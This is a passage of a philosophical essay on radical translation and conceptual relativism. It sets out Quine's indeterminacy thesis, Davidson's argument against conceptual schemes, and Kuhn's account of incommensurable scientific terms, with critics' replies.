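If evidence about meaning is not limited to behaviour, facts about the brain and about causes might favour one translation over another. Rabbits cause people to say "rabbit", and the rest of the universe does not, or not in the same way. That counts against taking the word to refer to the cosmic complement of rabbits. It counts less against rabbit stages, since whenever a rabbit causes a remark, some stage of the rabbit does too. So giving up behaviourism may not restore everything that common sense says about reference, but it would be enough to undermine Quine's confidence that there is no fact about which translation is right.

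Quine later became less sure of the part of translation he had considered safe. Two people share no nerve endings, so it is unclear what it means to say that the same stimulation prompts them both. Davidson suggested treating the rabbit itself, or whatever else in the surroundings causes both responses, as the stimulus. Quine kept stimulation at the body's surface and gave up the idea that speakers share stimulus meanings. On his late view, the linguist translates "Gavagai" by imagining herself in the speaker's position and asking what she would say there. He held that only the fluency of people's conversation and how well they deal with one another are "utterly factual".

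He therefore began to call manuals better or worse instead of right or wrong. This resembles his earlier suggestion that synonymy is a matter of degree, except that he now judges a manual by how well conversations go. By that measure two manuals can be equally good, and linguists who disagreed about the Kalaba fever sentence might both converse with the villagers without difficulty.

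## Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

If two linguists can translate the fever sentence differently and both get on well with the villagers, it is hard to say what would show that the villagers have a radically different idea of illness. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who had studied with Quine at Harvard, thought that nothing could. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, argues that nobody has made clear sense of the claim that people could have radically different conceptual schemes.

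Davidson argues against *conceptual relativism*, the view that reality itself depends on a scheme, so that something may be real in one scheme and not in another. He accepts milder differences, such as that what comes easily in one language may be hard to say in another, and that physicists have revised an idea as central as simultaneity. But people can explain such differences within a single language. He also distrusts the relativist's talk of schemes as points of view. Two people have different points of view on a mountain only if some map shows where both are standing, and a map that covered every conceptual scheme would itself be a shared scheme.

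One of Davidson's first examples is Whorf, who, Davidson says, wanted to show that Hopi and English cannot "be calibrated", yet used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. This is slightly unfair to Whorf, who had left room for calibrating languages. The example also proves less than it seems to, because Whorf often needs a paragraph of commentary for one short Hopi sentence, and explaining a sentence is different from translating it. An English speaker can explain a French pun, for instance, even when no English sentence reproduces it. Still, if Whorf's readers learn how Hopi speakers talk about days, Hopi is not as inaccessible to them as extreme relativism requires.

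### From schemes to languages

Davidson considers two ways in which translation might fail. In a complete failure, nobody can translate any significant range of sentences from one language into the other. In a partial failure, people can translate some sentences but not others. His argument against complete failure has six premises:

1. Two groups have completely different schemes only if translation between their languages fails completely.
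2. To make sense of that possibility, we need a test for whether something is a language that does not depend on our translating it.
3. The test on offer is that a language either organizes or fits some neutral content, such as experience or the world.
4. Organizing makes sense only where there are many objects to organize, and we can identify those objects only with terms like our own.
5. Fitting all the evidence adds nothing to being true.
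6. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation into a language we know.

The proposed test therefore depends on translation after all, and Davidson concludes that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense.

Davidson's first premise identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. He thinks that if people's schemes differ, their languages differ too, and that speakers of two languages share a scheme if someone can translate between them. If schemes were separate from languages, a mind with one set of categories would have to work with a language that had another, and we would have to ask which took priority. Davidson also thinks a person who lost language would lose the power of thought, so nobody can temporarily set aside all language to compare schemes from outside.

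This ties schemes to languages more tightly than Quine's examples did. On Quine's account, the two philosophers who disagreed about whether redness exists had different conceptual schemes, though both spoke English. Nevo makes a general objection of this kind in *In defence of a Dogma* (2004), where he accuses Davidson of equivocating in the inference from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes". Davidson would probably say that the two philosophers have different opinions about what exists, which they can state in their shared language. That is a reasonable description, but it means that he and Quine do not always use "conceptual scheme" for the same thing.

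Davidson considers a shortcut that would make the second premise unnecessary, which is to say that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. He believes this conclusion but doesn't assume it, because simply defining a language as something we can translate would not refute anyone. He also considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translating".

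### Organizing and fitting

The third premise describes what Davidson calls the dualism of scheme and content, or the "third dogma" of empiricism. Quine had attacked the first two: the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and the belief that each statement has its own experiences to confirm it. Someone who gives up both can no longer say which sentences are true by meaning alone, but may still think that a language as a whole shapes some raw material. Davidson finds this view in Whorf, who wrote that language arranges "the stream of sensory experience", and in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and Quine himself.

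Some of these writers thought that a new scheme appears when scientists come to accept many sentences they used to reject. Davidson answers by imagining himself as Minister of Scientific Language, ordering people to talk about states of the body instead of feelings and intentions. Even if a man obeys, Davidson can't tell whether the man's scheme has changed, because he may be using the new phrases exactly as he used the old ones. In the same way, scientists who seem to live in different worlds may be "only words apart".

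Davidson uses the example of a closet to attack the idea that a language organizes the world or experience. Someone who organizes a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. If you told him to leave those alone and organize the closet itself, he would not know what to do. In the same way, a language can organize the world only if the world already contains separate things. Two languages may then group those things differently, and one may have a predicate that nothing in the other matches. But we can point out the mismatch only because both languages can pick out the same things. The same argument applies to experience. If experience consists of events like stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, we have already divided it up in a familiar way, and any language that organizes such events must be much like ours.

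The idea of *fitting* experience applies to whole sentences, or to theories made of them. Quine had said that we test our beliefs against experience together, and Davidson asks what it would take for them to pass. They would have to fit all possible evidence, past, present and future, since even a false theory can fit the evidence so far. He thinks that to say this of a theory is just to say that it is true. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and mentioning an experience that the sentence fits adds nothing. So a scheme different from ours would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate.

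The sixth premise relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's *Convention T*, which requires a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each sentence *s*, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* translates *s* into the language of the theory. For example, a theory of truth for French, written in English, must imply that "*La neige est blanche*" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thinks Convention T captures our best understanding of truth. If he is right, we have little hope of understanding "true but not translatable".

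This is the weakest step in the argument. Convention T sets the conditions for an adequate theory of truth for a particular language, and nobody can write such a theory for a language she can't translate. It doesn't follow that she can't understand the claim that its sentences are mostly true. When Davidson wrote, nobody had deciphered Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, yet scholars could understand the question of whether a tablet recorded a delivery accurately. Davidson could reply that they assumed the tablets were translatable and merely lacked the evidence. He may be right, but their understanding of the question didn't depend on having a translation.

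Davidson himself also relies on a general notion of truth, since he thinks a linguist can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. He could reply that the linguist still wouldn't know whether the sentence *is* true, and so couldn't check that an untranslated language was largely true. That reply is correct, but it supports only the conclusion that nobody could confirm that an untranslatable language exists, not that such a language is impossible.

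### Charity and the yawl

Partial failure of translation is closer to what Whorf described, since he translated a good deal of Hopi without difficulty. Davidson's argument about partial failure depends on how a linguist begins to interpret a speaker. Suppose she knows only which sentences the speaker holds true. He holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson compares the speaker's acceptance of the sentence to the combined effect of two forces, which she has to separate.

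She can do this only by assuming something about one of them. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, she assumes that the speaker is mostly right. As far as she can, she assigns each sentence conditions that, in her own opinion, hold just when the speaker accepts it. The principle allows for error, and she should also consider how simple her theory is, how the speaker's upbringing may have affected him, and which mistakes are easy to explain. But he cannot be wrong about nearly everything, because then she would have no reason to think his sentences were about one thing rather than another.

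Davidson illustrates this with boats. Ketches and yawls both have a tall mast and a smaller one near the stern, but a yawl's smaller mast stands further back, behind the rudder post. You and a friend see a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may use "yawl" as you do and have mistaken the ketch for one. Or he may use "yawl" for boats that you call ketches, and have seen the boat correctly. The first explanation is quite likely if the boat was far off, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, Davidson thinks the second is more plausible.

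You could ask him where the smaller mast stood. If he says it was behind the rudder post, he probably misjudged the boat. But this helps only if he means the same thing you do by "behind" and "rudder post", and you assume he does because he usually seems to be right about such things. Each question you ask relies on further agreement.

The Kalaba speaker's fever sentence presents a similar choice. If the lexicographer translates it as "She has a fever", the speaker is right whenever he says it about someone who is hot and shivering. If she translates it as "A spirit is visiting her", she will think he is wrong, but she can easily explain his error because he grew up among people who believed in such visits. Charity slightly favours the first translation at first. It will favour the second if the villagers also leave food out for the visitor and ask it to go away, because their behaviour would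 make little sense without the belief. Even then, she has not settled whether the spirit is part of what the sentence means. Davidson says that "no general principle, or appeal to evidence" can force her to decide that people differ from us in their beliefs rather than their concepts.

Quine had noticed the same difficulty in the example of the rabbit and the fly, and it made him doubt that there is any fact about what a sentence means on its own. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people have concepts *or beliefs* radically different from ours. Either judgement would need a background of agreement, and the more agreement there is, the less radical the difference can be.

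Davidson's argument allows for small differences between people's concepts. Many useful distinctions, such as the one between bald men and others, lack a sharp line, and two people may have different concepts of a yawl. Davidson seems to accept such cases as long as nobody generalizes from them to a claim about a whole conceptual scheme.

Some philosophers have doubted that an interpreter should aim for agreement. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed that she should instead attribute the beliefs and desires she would expect a person to have in the speaker's circumstances. She would then rightly attribute a false belief to a medieval astronomer who says that the sun goes round the earth, because most of us would have believed it in his place. Davidson's allowance for explicable error gives much the same result, but Grandy's proposal leaves more room for widespread error, provided that we can understand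 the reasons for it.

There is a little evidence from fieldwork. Turska (2018), in *Conceptual Relativism and Linguistic Anthropology*, compared Quine's and Davidson's accounts with two field studies and found Davidson's more plausible. In one, Bronisław Malinowski studied how Trobriand Islanders, in Papua New Guinea, talked about their gardens. In the other, Benjamin Bailey studied Korean shopkeepers and African American customers in Los Angeles. The shopkeepers tended to show respect by keeping conversations brief and the customers by chatting, so each side could easily find the other rude. An interpreter who assumes that both sides care about respect can explain the bad feeling. Two studies cannot settle much, though, and anthropologists are unlikely to publish a study of people they failed to understand at all.

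### Inseparability without relativism

Davidson accepts something close to Quine's inseparability claim. He will not treat languages as "separable from souls", and his yawl example shows why nobody can work out what a speaker means without also working out much of what he believes. But he denies that this supports relativism. If meaning and belief can't be separated, a linguist who finds any meaning in a foreign sentence must also attribute beliefs to its speaker, and she can do that only by assuming that many of his beliefs match her own.

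Davidson has more trouble with Quine's claim that basic differences between languages often go with differences in scheme. He allows it for local differences, such as a predicate with no equivalent in another language. But if two peoples differed about time, space, forces and spirits all at once, he would say that no evidence could show that they had different schemes rather than many different opinions.

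Davidson argues that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly say that everyone has the same scheme either. He could still accept what Quine called the shared fund, but he would have to describe it as a large stock of common beliefs about things like rabbits, apples and the weather.

Whether Davidson's argument undermines the fixed-content assumption depends on what "content" means. Davidson attacks a dualism in which content is a raw material that exists before anyone describes it. The fixed-content assumption, which Quine called a fiction, uses "content" to mean what people express with a sentence, for example that there is a rabbit nearby. Someone can reject the raw material and still say that an English sentence and a Kalaba sentence both express this. Rejecting the dualism therefore undermines the assumption only if its defenders explain shared content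 as the same raw material under two sets of labels.

Davidson replaces synonymy with a weaker relation, agreement in belief and truth. His linguist can say that the Kalaba sentence is true just when there is a rabbit nearby, and that its speakers usually believe it on those occasions. This isn't enough for synonymy because it would not distinguish "creature with a heart" from "creature with kidneys". Davidson later required that such a theory also hold for cases that never arise, which would help here as Carnap's questions about unicorns do. But he agreed with Quine that several theories may fit a speaker equally well. Charity also concerns a speaker's beliefs as a whole, so it cannot guarantee that any particular pair of sentences matches.

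Someone may also object that the linguist finds the villagers mostly right by her standards only because she assumed they were. Davidson replies that until she has matched their sentences with hers, "there are no mistakes to make". This is very close to Quine's remark that the lexicographer has nothing to be right or wrong about, though Quine was criticizing the lexicographer's notion of synonymy and Davidson is defending the assumption of agreement. But if the linguist couldn't have gone wrong by assuming agreement, she can hardly report it afterwards as a discovery about the villagers.

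### Quine on the third dogma

Quine replied in "On the Very Idea of a Third Dogma" (1981) that he had never meant a conceptual scheme to be a third thing between language and the world. He said that where he had written of a very alien scheme, he would have been content to write of "a language awkward or baffling to translate" (quoted in Wang 2009, *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*). This clears him of part of the charge, but it also makes his earlier claim about languages and schemes much less interesting. On this reading, the claim amounts to little more than that very different languages are hard to translate.

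As Bergström explains in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Quine also distinguished two kinds of empiricism. The first is a theory of truth, which explains truth as fitting all possible sensory evidence. Quine agreed with Davidson that we should give this up. The second is a theory of evidence, which holds only that our reasons for believing anything about the world come through the senses. Quine kept this one, and thought it made science more than a search for beliefs that agree with one another.

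Quine can also explain how people with different theories share evidence without sharing an uninterpreted raw material. In *Pursuit of Truth* he points out that a child can learn an observation sentence about water as a single unit, in response to what is happening. The word "water" turns up in sentences about H₂O only later. The sentence is free of theory when taken as a whole, even though it is full of theory when taken word by word. Two communities could then accept matching sentences on the same occasions while the words in them belonged to very different theories.

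Davidson's best answer is that these communities can translate each other's observation sentences, so they share the background that he said any intelligible difference requires. He treated the rabbit itself as the stimulus partly because different causes might produce the same pattern of stimulation in two people, and he thought their sentences would then be about different things. Bergström defends Quine by arguing that stimulation can fix how each person is disposed to use a sentence, and that people mean the same by it if their dispositions match. Whoever is right, neither side now needs a neutral content that different schemes organize, which was the part of the dispute that bore on relativism.

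### Sentences that are not candidates for truth

Wang argues that Davidson refuted only Quine's notion of a scheme, which is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true. Wang thinks this notion was not worth defending. He finds it absurd to suppose that all Chinese speakers have one scheme just because they speak Chinese, since they do not share one set of beliefs. He takes a scheme to be the system of categories that a theory presupposes. This system helps determine which sentences can be true or false, but is not true or false itself.

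To find differences between schemes, Davidson looked at which sentences people accept and which they reject. Wang thinks that two schemes can instead differ over which sentences are candidates for truth. His example comes from traditional Chinese medicine, which explains disease as a loss of balance between yin and yang. A Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. According to Wang, a Western physician could neither assert nor deny this, because she would not see the point of saying it.

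She might be less baffled than Wang supposes. She could say that the sentence is false because there is no such thing as yin, just as a chemist today would reject the claim that burning wood gives off phlogiston. Philosophers disagree about whether "The present king of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false, but nobody thinks they have different conceptual schemes. So a gap in truth value is not, by itself, a reliable sign of a different conceptual scheme.

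The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking had made a related argument in the early 1980s. He held that some sentences are candidates for truth only for people who have a suitable *style of reasoning*, such as statistics or laboratory experiment. For instance, before officials began to count the unemployed, nobody could have argued for or against the statement that unemployment fell by half a per cent last year. Hacking's own example is the Renaissance physician Paracelsus, who recommended mercury for syphilis on the grounds that the metal bears the sign of the planet Mercury, which is also the sign of the marketplace, where people catch the disease. A modern reader knows what all these words refer to but can't see how one statement supports the next.

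Davidson's best answer is that the interpreter recognizes Paracelsus's argument as reasoning only because she takes him to be talking about a metal, a disease and a market, and to be right about much concerning each. Hacking explained the argument in modern English, much as Whorf explained Hopi. Someone could also say that Paracelsus had a false belief about how planets affect metals, which would make the difference one of opinion. But Hacking exposes a limit of the principle of charity. The principle requires the interpreter to look for conditions under which she would judge a sentence true, but this doesn't help if she doesn't know how one would argue for or against the sentence, so she has to learn the style of reasoning first.

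Wang also tries to save a form of the scheme–content dualism. He agrees that no experience comes to us without concepts, but he denies that the content of different schemes has to be neutral. He thinks evolution gave all human beings certain basic concepts, such as those of lasting objects, space, time, and identity over time. We use these concepts to experience an ordinary world of flowers and other people, and different traditions build their theories on it. Wang calls this "commonality without neutrality".

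Davidson could reply that Wang's concession is enough for his argument. If people share these basic concepts, they can translate much of each other's talk, so translation fails only in part. The interpreter then again has to decide whether a difference concerns concepts or beliefs. Wang would draw that line between sentences people hold firmly and those they readily give up, though he admits that the line is blurred and moves over time. A blurred line would still be of some use to a translator, who might explain yin in an introduction instead of treating every sentence about it as a separate medical error.

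### Homer's Greeks

Michael Forster objected in "On the Very Idea of Denying the Existence of Radically Different Conceptual Schemes" (1998) that historians who read ancient texts closely had found the sort of differences that Davidson ruled out on general grounds.

An objection like this depends on cases such as Homer's *aretē*, which translators often render as "virtue" or "excellence". In Homer, fast runners and horses have it. A character in the *Odyssey* says that Zeus takes away half of a man's *aretē* on the day the man is enslaved. Few modern readers think a person could lose virtue by being enslaved. "Excellence" suits the horses better, but it loses most of the connection with how a man ought to behave.

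Davidson would point out that the last paragraph explained *aretē* in English. That explanation relied on agreement about horses, running and slavery, and a Homeric Greek and a modern reader could apply the word to most of the same people. He could add that the passage about slaves may reveal a different opinion, that slavery makes people worse, rather than a different concept. Even readers who know the poems well may disagree about which it reveals.

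This answer works for one word at a time. It is less convincing if *aretē*, the words for shame and honour, and the words for gods and fate all fail to match their English counterparts and have to be explained in terms of one another. Each failure then removes some of the background needed to explain the others. Davidson considers a complete breakdown of translation and scattered local ones, but a failure across the whole of ethics or religion falls between the two. A translator could still understand enough talk about horses and weather to be sure that she was dealing with a language. Such a failure would also be about as much difference as Whorf or Cassirer ever claimed.

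### Concepts out of reach

Thomas Nagel argues against the idea that we can make sense only of concepts we could grasp. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They have a language and know many things, but they could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. One of them might wonder whether there are truths that no one like him could understand. He would be right, even though he couldn't give an example. If another argued, as Davidson does, that nothing counts as a language unless they can translate it, he would be wrong. Nagel thinks some other beings may understand things we never could, just as we understand things these people never could.

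Davidson mentions this kind of one-way failure only to say that he will "neglect possible asymmetries". The omission matters because translation between adults and young children is similarly one-way. An adult can put nearly everything a two-year-old says into her own words, but the child can't do the same for her. *Schemes and Rudiments* argues that how children acquire language and how languages evolve are inconsistent with the principle that people can translate any language into any other. Davidson could answer that the two-year-old will catch up and that the adult can interpret him in the meantime, but Nagel's people never catch up.

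Davidson's best reply is probably that we understand Nagel's story of the nine-year-olds only because we tell it from the position of those who can translate, and so know what the nine-year-olds are missing. When we suppose that other beings have concepts closed to us, we have nothing to which we can apply the words "concept" and "true". This doesn't remove the difficulty, because the nine-year-old who wondered whether there were truths beyond him was in the same position, and there were such truths. Davidson's argument seems to show that we could never identify such concepts, which is compatible with their existing.

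However, Nagel's case has little bearing on translation between human languages. *Incommensurability, relativism, scepticism* (2008) distinguishes schemes that humans could never have from rival schemes they could have, and only the second kind could separate Hopi speakers from English speakers. A healthy baby born in Ohio and brought up in a Kalaba village would learn to talk about spirits as well as anyone there. What she learned would be within human understanding, though she might be unable to put all of it into English.

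## Kuhn on terms that can be learned but not translated

The child from Ohio would learn the villagers' words directly, without first looking for English equivalents. Thomas Kuhn, whom Davidson had counted among the believers in conceptual schemes, came to think that adults do something similar when they study a remote people or an old science. In his late work he held that a term can depend so heavily on its speakers' picture of the world that no English expression can replace it, yet an English speaker can still learn to use it. If so, Davidson was right that we can understand other people's schemes, but wrong to think that this requires translating them.

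According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came to the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when he found passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed too absurd for Aristotle to have written. They made sense once he realized that the Greek word usually translated as "motion" also covers growth, decay and changes of quality. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called successive scientific theories *incommensurable*, a word he borrowed from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both, although anyone can see which is longer.

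Kuhn narrowed his claim of incommensurability over 20 years, as Sankey (1993) traces in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*. Many readers took the early version to mean that rival scientists cannot understand each other or compare their theories. By 1983 the claim concerned only translation, and only small groups of terms that depend on one another for their meaning. Scientists on both sides of a revolution use most of their other words in the same way.

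### Translation and interpretation

Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, separates two activities that he thought Quine had confused. A translator already knows both languages and replaces the words of a text with words or phrases from the other language. She may not add new words to her own language or give old ones new meanings. An interpreter may at first know only one language. She tries to learn how people use utterances or texts that make no sense to her, extending her own language if necessary.

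By this definition, Quine's linguist in the jungle is an interpreter. Once she has learned to recognize gavagais, she can translate the word if she finds an English description that fits them. But she may recognize them by features that English speakers neither notice nor have words for. In that case, Kuhn says, *gavagai* has no English translation, and English speakers who use it are speaking a little of the villagers' language.

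This is a strict definition of translation, since working translators borrow words and write footnotes. Kuhn admits in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that he is not quite describing what they do. He has in mind a manual like Quine's, with rules for replacing strings of words without turning truths into falsehoods. Quine thought there could be many equally good manuals for one language, whereas Kuhn thought there is often "none at all".

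Kuhn's everyday example is the French adjective *doux*. French speakers apply it to honey, wool, underseasoned soup, a memory, a slope and a wind, where an English translator might write "sweet", "soft", "bland", "tender" or "gentle". Kuhn thinks that *doux* expresses a single concept for French speakers and that English speakers have no equivalent, so each English word captures only part of it. He denies that *doux* is ambiguous like "bank", which a translator can render without loss by picking the sense the author intended.

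The variety of English translations does not establish this, because *doux* could have several related senses, as *kulini* may in Yankunytjatjara. One could ask French speakers whether calling both the wool and the slope *doux* in one sentence sounds like a pun. If it does, they probably treat the word as having separate senses. Even if Kuhn is right about *doux*, a translator can usually find a good English word for it in any one sentence. She has difficulty when an author relies on the connection between the uses, for example by comparing a voice to honey and then to wool.

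### What happened to phlogiston

Scientific authors rely on such connections all the time. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn because they contain *phlogiston*, which they release in burning. On this theory, a metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earthy powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston, turned it back into metal. The chemists called phlogiston a *principle*, meaning an ingredient that gives its own character to whatever contains it. It made substances flammable and explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

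In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He concluded that the gas could absorb a great deal of phlogiston from the candle because it was air without its own phlogiston, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". Chemists now call it oxygen. But it is hard to say what Priestley was talking about, because phlogiston does not exist and so nothing is air from which phlogiston has been removed.

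The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed an answer in "Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change" (1978). He argued that "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things on different occasions. When Priestley described what it was like to breathe dephlogisticated air, he meant the gas he had collected, which was oxygen. When he used the term for whatever remains once air has lost its phlogiston, he was referring to nothing. A historian can say in modern English what each use referred to and work out which statements were true. This explains how Priestley could discover so much about oxygen while believing in a substance that does not exist.

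Kuhn agreed that historians can use modern chemistry to identify what the old terms referred to, but he denied that this gives a translation. An invented sentence in Priestley's style shows why: "A candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air, because such air has no phlogiston and readily takes up what the candle gives off." Following Kitcher, one can replace the first part with "A candle burns brightly in oxygen". But the explanation after "because" relies on phlogiston, which doesn't exist, so modern chemistry has no equivalent for it, and only the true report about the candle can be translated.

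Kuhn objected that a text full of such replacements would hide why the chemists used one term throughout, or why they thought one statement supported the next. To understand this, a reader has to learn "phlogiston", which requires learning "principle" and "element" in their old senses. Sankey explains that modern chemistry has no equivalents for these terms either, and that the reader has to learn them as a group.

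Kitcher could answer that he never meant readers to rely on the replacements alone. A historian can add that Priestley sometimes picked out his gas by pointing to a sample and sometimes by its supposed composition. This commentary would make the text much clearer, but only by teaching readers how Priestley used his term, which by Kuhn's definition is interpretation rather than translation. Kitcher and Kuhn disagree less about what a historian should do than about what a good translation has to preserve. Kitcher's replacements may be enough if a translation only has to preserve reference, but not if it also has to preserve the chemists' reasoning.

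### Learning words and laws together

Kuhn's account of how students learn physics explains why some terms are learned together. *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how students acquire Newton's terms "force", "mass" and "weight". Teachers use almost no definitions. They show students springs, falling stones and sliding blocks of ice, and apply the new terms to them in sentences, some of which state laws of nature.

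Students can learn "mass" in at least two ways. After learning to measure force with a spring balance, they may learn Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and take a body's mass to be whatever makes the law hold. They can then discover by observation that bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses. Other students could start from the law of gravity, use it to learn what mass is, and discover the second law by experiment. Each group learns one law as part of the language and the other as a fact about the world.

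The two groups will apply "mass" to the same bodies and agree about both laws, so they have no reason to notice the difference until an observation conflicts with the theory. Kuhn imagines that astronomers find the Moon moving in a way that Newton's theory cannot explain. The first group could consider changing the law of gravity, but would feel bound by their language to keep Newton's second law. The second group would be free to change the second law and keep the law of gravity.

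This gives the inseparability claim some support that Quine's original paragraph lacked. Kuhn says that such lessons teach students about "both the world and the language". This also suggests that the question about the Kalaba fever sentence may have no single answer. One villager may have learned the sentence at the bedsides of hot, shivering people, and another from stories about spirits. As long as everyone believes that spirits cause fevers, the two will use the sentence on the same occasions. They would disagree about whether it applied only if they both thought that no spirit had caused a particular fever.

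Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, reports that Kuhn called himself an "unregenerate Whorfian". Kuhn's evidence is better than Whorf's in one respect, because Priestley and Newton wrote down their theories at length, while Whorf had to infer what Hopi speakers thought mainly from their grammar. But Kuhn's evidence comes from specialists, who learn their terms in formal training and argue about how to use them, so it doesn't show that people learn words for illness or time in the same way.

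### Kinds that may not overlap

English speakers borrowed "algebra" and "taboo", but an interpreter who has learned a foreign term cannot always add it to English. Kuhn's later theory explains why. It concerns *kind terms*, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet", which sort things into kinds. *The Road Since Structure*, his presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, states a *no-overlap principle*, under which two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. Dogs and mammals may share members because all dogs are mammals, but no dog may also be a cat. If people found an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they could not just invent a word for it. They would have to redraw part of their classification, as zoologists did after they encountered the platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young.

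"Water" shows that an old category can overlap a modern one without matching it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the word already referred to H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew water's composition, because people used it for the same stuff we do. Kuhn replied that ice and steam are also H₂O, but chemists in 1750 did not count them as water because they still distinguished substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous. For some of them, "water" meant liquid in general.

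| | Solid | Liquid | Vapour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O | ice | liquid water | steam |
| Alcohol | frozen alcohol | liquid alcohol | alcohol vapour |

The modern kind H₂O covers the top row, and "water", as those chemists used it, covers the middle column. They share one cell, liquid water, but neither contains the other.

If a modern chemist added the old kind to her classification, a glass of liquid water would belong to both the old kind and the modern one. When it froze, it would remain the same substance under the modern kind but become a different substance under the old one. She can't accept both results as chemistry. Kuhn points out that in the 1780s chemists stopped treating the difference between solids, liquids and gases as a difference between substances, which moved water into a new category and also changed the boundaries of many other kinds.

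The modern English word "liquid" applies to the samples in the middle column, but it describes a state that almost any substance can be in, while the older chemists thought their word "water" named a kind of matter. Translating "water" as "liquid" therefore preserves its extension but loses how those chemists classified the samples.

The objection does expose a weakness in the principle, however, because many English categories overlap harmlessly. Some poisons are minerals, for example, and some are plants. Kuhn would have to limit his principle to kinds that belong to one classification and serve the same purpose in it. That limit is reasonable, but it means that an overlap alone does not show that a foreign term cannot join our language. One also has to show that the term would serve the same purpose as one of ours in the same classification.

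Kuhn thinks that some kind terms, such as "gold", are easy to translate because most languages have a word for the kind, and the word occupies much the same place in each. This fits Quine's idea of a shared fund of conspicuous things. But some ancient writers believed that metals ripen in the earth from lead through iron and silver into gold, so even with "gold", speakers could disagree about when a metal becomes gold.

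### Whether learning amounts to translation

Putnam objected that it is "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Davidson made the same complaint about Kuhn as about Whorf. Sankey replies in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (1991) that translation is a relation between two languages, while understanding is a relation between a person and one language. Children understand their first language without translating it from anything. A language may lack the means to express something that one of its speakers understands in another language.

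Katz would answer that if an English speaker can understand a thought, some English sentence must be able to express it, perhaps using new words. Sankey accepts this for English as a whole, since English can absorb any vocabulary. But he thinks this makes the claim trivial, because a language that can take in any foreign word can express whatever that word expresses. A theory's special vocabulary is more limited. Modern chemists cannot introduce "phlogiston" as a name for one of their substances, because their theory excludes such a substance.

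This reply makes untranslatability depend partly on what we count as a single language. If "phlogiston" is an English word, as its presence in dictionaries suggests, then English speakers can state Priestley's theory in English. Kuhn can still say that they cannot state it in the terms of modern chemistry. I think this claim is more interesting, and it doesn't depend on what is in the dictionary.

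A defender of Katz could also avoid adding any words. In 1970 the American philosopher David Lewis showed how to define all the new terms of a theory at once by the roles the theory gives them. Instead of using "phlogiston", one would speak of the thing that all inflammable bodies contain, that leaves them when they burn, that turns a calx into a metal, and so on. If "principle" and "element" have special senses, their roles go into the same definition.

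This comes close to giving Katz what he wants, although it requires enough other words that both groups use alike. But it supports the fixed-content assumption less than it seems to, because each sentence about phlogiston now includes much of eighteenth-century chemistry. The translator has matched Priestley's content by including his theory, whereas the lexicographer had hoped to separate what his words meant from what he believed. The translator would also have to decide which beliefs belong in the definition. Chemists who believed in phlogiston disagreed about whether it had weight, and if the definition settled that question, some of them would turn out not to have been talking about phlogiston.

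### The bilingual

A historian who has learned both vocabularies might have two conceptual schemes, or one that has grown to include both. Kuhn says that she can add the old terms to her own but must keep the two sets separate, and that everyone in a conversation must know which set she is using. He compares the old terms to "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Nobody uses "grue" to describe emeralds outside a philosophical discussion. Kuhn concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because "grue" can be defined in terms of "green" and "blue". So the need to keep two vocabularies apart does not prove that one cannot be translated into the other.

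Whether someone who knows two vocabularies has one enlarged conceptual scheme or two seems to depend on the terms. Someone who speaks French and English can call wool both *doux* and "soft" and believe both. The two words don't conflict, so it is natural to say that she has one enlarged scheme. A historian of chemistry can't combine her vocabularies in this way, because she can explain a fire as Priestley would have and then as a modern chemist would, but she can't accept both explanations. Davidson would probably say that she has one scheme, which includes many beliefs about what Priestley thought. That describes her own opinions well, but it leaves out her ability to reason as Priestley did about cases he never discussed, which she could have without sharing any of his conclusions.

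Kindi cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people who have acquired "a second first language" can recognize what cannot be translated between their two languages. Their judgement deserves some weight, since they know what a translation would lose. But Quine's doubt about bilinguals applies here too, because they may disagree about which sentences match.

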